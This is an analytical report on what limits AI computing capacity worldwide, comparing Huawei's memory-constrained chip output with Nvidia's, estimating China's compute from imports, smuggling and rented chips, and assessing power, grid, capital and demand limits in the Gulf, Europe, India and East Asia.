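The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM just before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of it, or 166 million gigabytes, and had used about 122 million by the end of 2025. At 128 gigabytes a chip, and with a fifth of packages failing, the rest would be enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in 2025, which would have saved part of the stockpile. The smuggling figures are the weakest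 part of the estimate, since Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. It calls the result highly speculative.

The slower memory limits what half of Huawei's chips can do well. The 950PR suits the first stage of a request, when a model processes the user's whole text at once, because that stage needs mostly arithmetic. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

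About 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from supplies that will run out or that American authorities are trying to cut off. Chinese HBM supports 120,000 H100 equivalents, about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The total of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. This is only partial confirmation, because Epoch AI took the figure for the 950PR, half of the total, from another press report about Huawei's plans. But even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. An error of 50 per cent in either direction would not change the conclusion.

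### From scarce memory to weak chips

Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, compared with 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for just under 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028, about eight times as much as in 2026.

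But this growth would mostly replace other memory. If the foreign HBM ran out and Huawei stopped making chips with slower memory, as its published plans suggest, Huawei's total output would rise only from 880,000 to about 1 million H100e in two years. Over the same period, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million.

Epoch AI splits the gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each chip provides per gigabyte of memory. The figures cover only the Huawei chips that Chinese HBM can support.

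| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main constraint starts to move from memory to chip performance by 2028. Memory accounts for about 81 per cent of the gap in 2026 and 52 per cent in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale because the advantages in memory and chip performance multiply. Memory can still limit production in 2028, since twice as much HBM would let Huawei make twice as many chips, provided that SMIC could supply the logic dies. Huawei could instead put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer output might then become the limit.

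Chip performance is hard to improve because SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 per cent denser. Yet Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both raise the risk of defects. Huawei has already shrunk each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably so that more of them work.

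After that, Huawei hopes to stack layers of logic, first in phone chips and then, in 2030, in its AI chips. Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, of which 70 per cent work. With the same number of defects per square millimetre, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so even if the bonding never failed, about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the AI stacks. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei stacks its AI chips.

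Huawei does better on some measures. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the chips it could make with Chinese HBM would equal 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. This helps with models whose work can be split across many chips, but distant chips must share slower connections. Huawei does not publish measurements of how much this slows the system.

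In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, far more than it makes now. But Nvidia's output is on course to double every year between 2026 and 2028. If it kept doubling until 2030, Huawei's output would be 3 to 4.5 per cent of Nvidia's, about the same as now.

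### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Huawei's annual output is only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total from all sources at 2.8 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
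| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain because it comes from sales records. These imports include about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 American export rules. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, so all 1.5 million count as only 224,000 H100e. But it has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. The H100e total therefore understates how many users China can serve.

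Huawei accounts for a little under four-fifths of the Chinese-made chips, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others account for the rest. If these shares stay the same, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones. The true figure would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4 million. But some errors may be larger than their stated ranges, particularly for rented chips, where ChinaTalk had to guess how much it had missed.

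Two other figures support the estimate. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. The other figure comes from an official Chinese speech, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The error could still be large, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

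Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then, about 9 per cent were in China, and China used about 14 per cent. The share it used is close to the 12 to 14 per cent in Dean's forecast, which also counted rented chips. Europe 2031 gives 5 per cent, based on data about who owns the chips.

Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with the roughly 282,000 H100e that smugglers diverted according to indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. With the central assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, this method gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which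 gives about 700,000.

These results are reassuringly close, but both depend on a few guesses. Two alleged schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the H100e in the first method's records. In one, employees of the American company Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. News of that case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. By the price test, this is good evidence that chips are scarce in China, although part of the premium pays for the smugglers' risk. Chinese buyers have reason to pay the premium because, even at double the price, Nvidia's B300 costs less per H100e than Huawei's 950DT. The B300 normally costs about $40,000 and provides roughly 2.5 H100e, or $32,000 per H100e when the price doubles. The 950DT costs about $40,000 per H100e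 if it sells for $20,000, which Epoch AI thinks is a reasonable price.

Licensed imports could relieve the shortage faster than Chinese factories. The American government has adopted a policy of licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this would give China more high-end chips than it could otherwise get. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 880,000 of them would match the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. But when ChinaTalk made its estimate, the orders were unconfirmed and held up by regulators. In late April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments uncertain. Forecasts should therefore include large H200 deliveries in China's 2026 stock only with evidence that they arrived.

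### The American rule on rented chips

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Most are in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies can use Nvidia's newest chips without importing them. These chips are probably useful for large training runs, because a company can send its data abroad once and train the model entirely inside the foreign data centre. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay would hardly affect the speed of training. Chinese restrictions on exporting users' data are probably a bigger obstacle, as one reader objected.

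Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, may be an example of a Chinese developer turning to chips abroad. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of acquiring restricted servers and using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to ChinaTechNews's source, and Kratsios did not publicly prove the claim. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that in early November the company was looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law still allowed.

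Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries.

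The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100e. xAI's Memphis site had more than a hundred times as many in 2024. The rule counts connected data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

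The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. But the restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies only when a supplier knows its chips will go to one. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about existing data centres could be challenged legally, and the government could grant licences. How much computing power China loses will therefore depend on enforcement.

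If Chinese companies lost all of it, their computing power would fall by about 36 per cent on ChinaTalk's central estimates. Replacing the lost computing power would take about eleven months of production by all Chinese chip designers at their 2026 rate, and those chips could not be used for growth.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the company expects this interval could grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release needs a fixed amount of computing, doubling the interval implies that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad. A company in Moonshot's position might exaggerate the harm to win an exemption or play it down to reassure investors.

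Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already missed its November date for a new flagship model. The delay is poor evidence of the rule's effect, because the rule had been in force for only a week and one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. The same source said the rule could now delay the release into 2027. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving the market, but prices can move that much for other reasons.

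### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government has also made foreign chips harder to get. When the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes, and sales did not resume. Later that year, regulators reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

Beijing is probably giving up computing power now to get more later, so its refusal of Nvidia chips doesn't show that China has enough chips. Huawei needs customers to pay for new production and find faults in its software, and it would have fewer of them if Chinese developers could buy Nvidia chips freely. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad show that these developers would rather have the computing power now.

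The policy has a drawback because Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If many developers have to use Huawei's chips, they may improve the software faster than its present quality suggests, though Epoch AI thinks this has barely begun.

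Subsidies support the same aim. In 2024 the finance ministry and state-owned banks set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Some western provinces also offer cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. The fund can pay for new memory and logic factories, but it cannot buy the lithography machines that China is barred from importing. Money can therefore do more to ease Chinese chipmakers' shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than to make each chip more powerful.

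### Can cheap electricity make up for too few chips?

Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of computation. Europe 2031 gives China 11 per cent of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but 5 per cent in H100e. With world totals of 30 GW and 20 million H100e, that is 3.3 kW per H100e in China and 1.4 kW elsewhere, a ratio of about 2.3. New Nvidia servers need about 0.84 kW per H100e, including cooling and losses, so at the same ratio new Chinese servers may need about 2 kW. The table uses 2 kW as a central estimate and 3.3 kW as a cautious one.

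| Chips to power | At Nvidia's efficiency (GW) | At 2 kW per H100e (GW) | At 3.3 kW per H100e (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output (880,000 H100e) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| All chips inside China (1.8 million) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output (23 million) | 19 | 46 | 76 |

Lower efficiency adds 1 to 2 GW to the power that Huawei's 2026 chips need. Even the cautious total of 2.9 GW is about 3 per cent of the effective capacity that China expects to add that year. If each H100e needed 2 kW, Huawei would have to produce more than five times as many to use a tenth of that added capacity. One more gigawatt would therefore allow almost no extra AI, so the shadow price of electricity for Chinese AI as a whole is close to zero.

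The last row shows that this would stop being true at a large enough scale. If Huawei matched Nvidia's output with its present chips, those chips would need roughly half to three-quarters of the effective power capacity China adds in a year, and other users are already expected to need all of it. China would then have to build many more power plants, which it could probably do faster than the United States. But Huawei would also have to make about 39 million chips a year instead of 1.5 million.

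Cheap power offsets little of the higher cost of Chinese chips. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100e that draws 2 kW uses about $1,050 of electricity a year. Huawei's chips cost about $24,000 more per H100e than Nvidia's at normal prices, or $6,000 a year over four years, so free electricity would cover about a sixth of the difference. Huawei's chips compare better for generating text, which depends more on memory speed, because Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

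Electricity does help China get more out of the chips it has. Operators can keep running old, inefficient chips that an American company would replace to free up power. They can also link hundreds of weak chips with optical connections that use a lot of power, as Huawei does, or run chips faster than is efficient. These methods may get some extra computing power from each chip, but not nearly enough to make up the 25-fold difference between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

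## What limits AI in the Gulf, Europe, India and East Asia?

China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, which most other countries can get more easily. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the American government enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in arms-embargoed states such as China. European Union members, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can import the chips without a licence, but they need the money to buy them and somewhere to run them. The Gulf states have faced stricter rules.

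### What a delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, models the value of a 100 MW AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries, taking into account chips, construction, power, taxes and revenue. An American site is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay lowers that value by $550 million and a doubling of electricity prices lowers it by $441 million, while a hot climate lowers it by only $60 million. Chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so countries differ mainly in how soon a company can switch them on.

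| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Value lost compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | None (gain of about $90 million) |
| United States | 24 | – |
| United Kingdom | 34 | About $460 million |
| South Korea | 40 | About $730 million |
| Germany | 42 | About $830 million |

The last column applies the American cost of delay to every country, so it shows only the effect of time. The times are uncertain because they come partly from announced projects, which often open late, and because they leave out early planning and land permits. This probably favours countries with many announcements and few finished sites. A site's value also depends heavily on its customers. In the model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds 8.5 per cent to that value, more than twice the UAE's overall advantage over the United States.

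### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money, gas, sunshine and a government that can order its utilities to serve data centres first, but it depends on American companies for chips and the most advanced models. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners for $30 billion.

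US export licences were the first obstacle. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) dates the first approval for G42 to 19 November 2025. It allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Current Nvidia servers need about 2.1 kW per chip, including cooling, and Humain's plans imply 3.1 kW. At those rates 35,000 chips need 74 to 109 MW, so G42's licence covered between a third and a little over half of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The US government had also considered letting the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, which would need 1 to 1.5 GW. According to an opinion piece from CEPA, a think tank, those discussions centred on where the chips would be and who would operate them.

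In July 2026 the United States removed most of this obstacle. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can now import advanced chips into the country without a licence. Other companies in the UAE must still apply. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts, and both are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the change, citing concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. Forecasts of Emirati capacity should therefore allow for the possibility that a future administration will reverse the policy.

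The UAE's companies need finished buildings as well as licences, so even after the change its computing power cannot grow as fast as they order chips. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. That is 4 per cent of the planned campus, and a completed building may still be waiting for its chips. The work is roughly on schedule, since 22 months from the ceremony in May 2025 would be March 2027.

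War has made the rest of the plan less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across the country and might put some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

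Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war with a six-month construction delay would make an Emirati site worth 1.7 per cent less than an American one. If a long war delayed construction by a year, the gap would be 7.8 per cent. Even the second estimate may be too low, because it assumes that war insurance costs 1 per cent of capital expenditure a year. The paper also cites a price of 5 per cent after the fighting began ($5 million for $100 million of cover). Few investors would pay that for long, so governments might have to bear the risk.

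The UAE has plenty of electricity for AI at the present scale. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of current national demand. The first 200 MW would therefore use about 1 per cent, but the UAE would have to build many more power plants to supply the whole campus.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. In August 2025 Humain planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam by the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Its Nvidia cloud service is now running, but MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches NVIDIA Blackwell AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* gives a target of only about 35 MW by mid-2027. Another project, at Oxagon on the Red Sea, was supposed to have 1.5 GW running by 2028, but only the first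 100 MW is now expected that year, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

Saudi companies still need American licences, but these are probably not holding Humain back. A 35 MW site would use 11,000 to 17,000 Nvidia chips, less than half the number Humain is already allowed to buy. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that a further 84 MW would take about 27,000 chips. The licence would matter more if Humain completed that expansion. Security conditions attached to the licence may also have slowed deliveries.

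Money is tighter in Saudi Arabia than the country's oil wealth suggests. Humain wants 3 GW of capacity by 2030, which would cost $130 billion to $150 billion at current American prices. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports $667 million in state loans and about $2.6 billion in shareholder contributions. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) says Humain was also seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors in September. Together these sums would cover about 4 per cent of the cost. Foreign customers and partners may pay for much of the rest, but they have not yet committed enough to build anything near 3 GW.

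The larger of the two state loans, $373 million, pays for up to 1 GW of grid connections, and the smaller pays for 25 MW of chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) concludes that connections are becoming the bottleneck. That is possible, but any sensible developer orders substations years before chips, regardless of which is scarcer.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia mainly want to host and use AI. G42's chief executive describes AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and 50 MW of the Saudi company Humain's planned expansion is for an unnamed American customer. Emirati institutes do train their own models, such as Falcon, but on a much smaller scale than the frontier labs. More capacity in the Gulf would therefore mostly increase the computing power available to American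 companies.

### The European Union

The EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Politicians often blame electricity prices, which for European industry have recently been two to three times the American level. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price lowers a site's value by about 4 per cent and tripling it lowers the value by about 9 per cent, slightly more than the loss from Germany's 18 extra months of waiting. Prices therefore matter more than Carnegie's emphasis on speed suggests. But electricity normally costs less than a tenth of a data centre's revenue, so a company with enough customers could still make a profit.

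Grid waits are harder to solve with money. The German grid is among the most congested in Europe, and some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium to avoid the queue. Permits add to the delay, and the 42 months for Germany don't include the early planning stage. In April 2025 the European Commission promised faster permits and set a goal of at least tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling in that time means growing 17 to 25 per cent a year, while the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year.

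Better grids in Europe would mostly attract foreign companies. The EU has no cloud company the size of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and none of the five labs with the most computing power is European. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A data-centre developer can borrow against a lease to one of them much more easily than against a lease to a start-up. Mistral, the best-known European AI developer, could not afford a gigawatt of computing capacity even if the German grid could power it. Grid connections therefore limit how much computing Europe can host, while a lack of capital and large customers keeps European AI developers from training frontier models.

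The EU's main response is its plan for AI gigafactories, large computing centres with public and private owners. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025 but did not open the formal call until 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In the first six months of that interval, OpenAI's site at Abilene went from its first chip delivery to having about 100,000 chips. No gigafactory was under construction in June 2026.

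The call covers up to seven sites. Public funding is more than €10 billion, including member states' share, and the EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. At $1.15 to the euro, the full €30 billion would buy 0.7 to 0.8 GW at American prices, or roughly 100 MW per site. With current chips, the seven sites together would have 830,000 to 950,000 H100e, less than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. They could train good models and give researchers more computing power, but they will be far too small for a frontier lab by the time they open.

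Europe does better in scientific computing. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers and that a second machine of its class will arrive in France in 2027. The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity, because most companies do not enter their clusters. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

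### France and Britain

France has surplus electricity, thanks in part to its nuclear plants. Its net exports in 2024 were 89 TWh, an average of about 10 GW. That would power about 12 million H100e, more than half of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, when French homes use a lot of electric heating, and France's neighbours would have to replace whatever it stopped exporting. But France could power a few gigawatts of data centres without building a new fleet of power plants, and the government has prepared sites with grid connections to attract developers.

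France is short of investment and customers. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, investors pledged €109 billion for AI in France, including money from the UAE for a campus of up to 1 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier. The main limit was finance if these sites open on time and fill with customers quickly, and demand if they open but stay half empty.

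Britain has the opposite combination. It has excellent researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google decides where to put its chips. Britain's industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and five or more elsewhere, and some power projects have waited ten years or longer. The Carnegie model's figure of 34 months is shorter because some sites generate their own power.

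Grid connections are probably the main limit on hosting AI in Britain. The government estimated in 2025 that the country would need at least 6 GW of data centres suitable for AI by 2030, but publicly disclosed plans come to only 1.4 GW. The government has designated AI growth zones, where it promises quicker permits and grid connections. Cheaper power would also help, but it would not move a project forward in the connection queue.

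### India

India has many engineers, low construction costs and one of the world's largest groups of AI users. It can import chips freely, but its own developers cannot afford many. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). OpenAI expects to spend forty times as much on computing power in 2026 alone. By late 2025 the mission had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, which researchers and start-ups could rent for less than a dollar an hour. Even if every one matched an H100, they would make up only 0.2 per cent of the world's stock.

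The mission aims to train models for Indian languages and uses, and has given computing power to companies such as Sarvam AI. The 38,000 chips are enough for that work but not for competing with the frontier labs. Demand at the subsidised rent doesn't show how scarce chips are, because almost anyone would want one at that price.

Foreign companies can afford much more. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, twelve times the mission's budget. For projects like this, the limit is more likely to be a reliable power connection. India had over 500 GW of generating capacity by late 2025 and a record peak demand of 250 GW, so a few gigawatts for AI would be a small addition nationally. But much of that capacity is solar, and power lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, with land disputes often adding years more. Phillips-Robins and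 colleagues describe a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai that opened six years after the developer bought the land. They rank India fifth of their ten countries, and calculate that it would be second if projects took a year less.

Many of India's best AI researchers work abroad, mostly in the United States. Their absence weakens Indian labs, but it is partly a result of the other shortages. Researchers who want to train large models have to go where the chips are, and India has few. Bringing researchers home without more computing power would therefore do little for frontier AI, and extra chips would help less without experienced people to use them.

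Weak paid demand may matter as much as any of these. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a year of a paid ChatGPT plan for free. Companies give products away for many reasons, but the offer suggests few Indians were willing to pay the normal price. Even a large number of users cannot finance many chips if each pays little. Capital, power connections and demand probably limit India together, so relieving just one would bring modest gains.

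### East Asia

Taiwan and South Korea make the logic dies and memory that the rest of the world lacks, but both import more than 90% of their energy. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and a referendum on restarting it failed that August because too few people voted in favour. Since 2024 the state utility, Taipower, has refused to supply new data centres larger than 5 MW in the north of the island, where most customers are. Because it is turning away willing buyers, Taipower must be short of power or transmission lines there, whatever its official price.

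Taiwan's electricity also supports several times as much AI computing abroad when it is used to make chips as it would in a Taiwanese data centre. TSMC's factories used about 25 TWh in 2023, an average of nearly 3 GW, to make chips of all kinds. Even if their consumption has grown by half since then, it is far below the 28 GW or so that the AI chips sold in 2026 alone will need when they run. A power shortage in Taiwan would therefore do much more harm to AI by stopping the factories than by delaying a few local data centres.

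South Korea wants to host AI and to train its own models, and in August 2025 its government chose five teams to build them. That October, Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The chips would need roughly 0.5 to 0.8 GW of power. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major AI cluster operating in the country, and more than half of its recent grid upgrades were late. One transmission line from the power plants on the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. South Korea has chips on order and companies able to pay for them, so grid connections are the most likely limit.

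Japan has money, too, but SoftBank, one of its biggest technology investors, is putting much of its money into Stargate in the United States. In Japan, data centres cluster around Tokyo and Osaka, where land is expensive and new grid connections can take many years. Eastern Japan runs on 50-hertz electricity and western Japan on 60-hertz, and in 2025 the converters between them could carry only 2.1 GW, so spare power in one half of the country is of limited use in the other. The government is encouraging companies to build in Hokkaido and Kyushu, which have more land and renewable power. Training could easily move there, but many companies want their other systems close to Tokyo. Japan's developers mostly train smaller models for Japanese customers, so low demand for very large clusters may also be holding construction back.

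Singapore has the clearest shortage. It generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported gas and already had more than 1.4 GW of data centres in 2024. The government paused approvals of new ones from 2019 to 2022 and has rationed them since. Its 2024 plan offered at least 300 MW of new capacity, about as much as OpenAI had opened at Abilene by April 2026. Solar power could not make up the shortfall, since panels for a single 1 GW data centre would cover 3 to 11 per cent of the country. Many developers have gone to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper. The American licence rule of November 2026, which also covers Singapore, could become a second limit, but the country would have little room for more chips even without it.

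### The likely limits compared

The evidence is strongest where a government or utility openly rations power, and weakest where several shortages occur together. In India and much of the EU, a new grid connection would help a foreign cloud company more than a local developer, which would still lack money and customers. The table gives the main limit on what each place is trying to do now. Almost none of these places has companies that could train a frontier model even if that limit disappeared.

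| Place | Main aim | Likely limit in late 2026 | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Host and sell AI services | Construction and security (chip licences until July) | Buildings for 200 MW of a planned 5 GW, despite licence-free imports | Medium |
| Saudi Arabia | Host and use | Construction and finance | 35 MW due by mid-2027, with over half the licensed chips unused | Medium |
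| EU outside France | Host, and train through gigafactories | Grid connections for hosting; capital and customers for training | 42-month wait in Germany; €30 billion sought against $670 billion in American spending | Medium |
| France | Host and train | Investment and demand | Net exports averaging 10 GW, but few large sites | Medium |
| Britain | Host and use | Grid connections, then power prices | Waits of five years or more outside Scotland | High |
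| India | Host, and train smaller models | Capital, power connections and paid demand together | Small public budget, slow power lines, free subscriptions | Low |
| Taiwan | Make chips | Electricity | Ban on large new data centres in the north | High for hosting |
| South Korea | Make memory, host and train | Grid connections | 260,000 chips promised, over half of grid upgrades late | Medium |
| Japan | Use, and train smaller models | Connections and land near big cities, perhaps demand | Long local waits and a divided grid | Low |
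| Singapore | Host for the region | Land and electricity | Government rationing and the move to Johor | High |

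## Is money or skilled labour the limit anywhere?

Lack of capital keeps European and Indian developers from training frontier models. The companies that do train them, nearly all American or Chinese, have far more to spend and can attract some of the world's best researchers. A shortage of money or skilled people could still limit these companies, but investors can provide or withhold billions of dollars within weeks, while a good researcher takes many years to train.

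### Spending by American cloud companies

The largest cloud companies pay for most of the world's AI data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital expenditure at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure must include an estimate for the last quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year.

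For 2027 they have promised only that spending will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects slightly more from the trend. Much of this money is already committed. Google alone has agreed to make $924 billion of future purchases.

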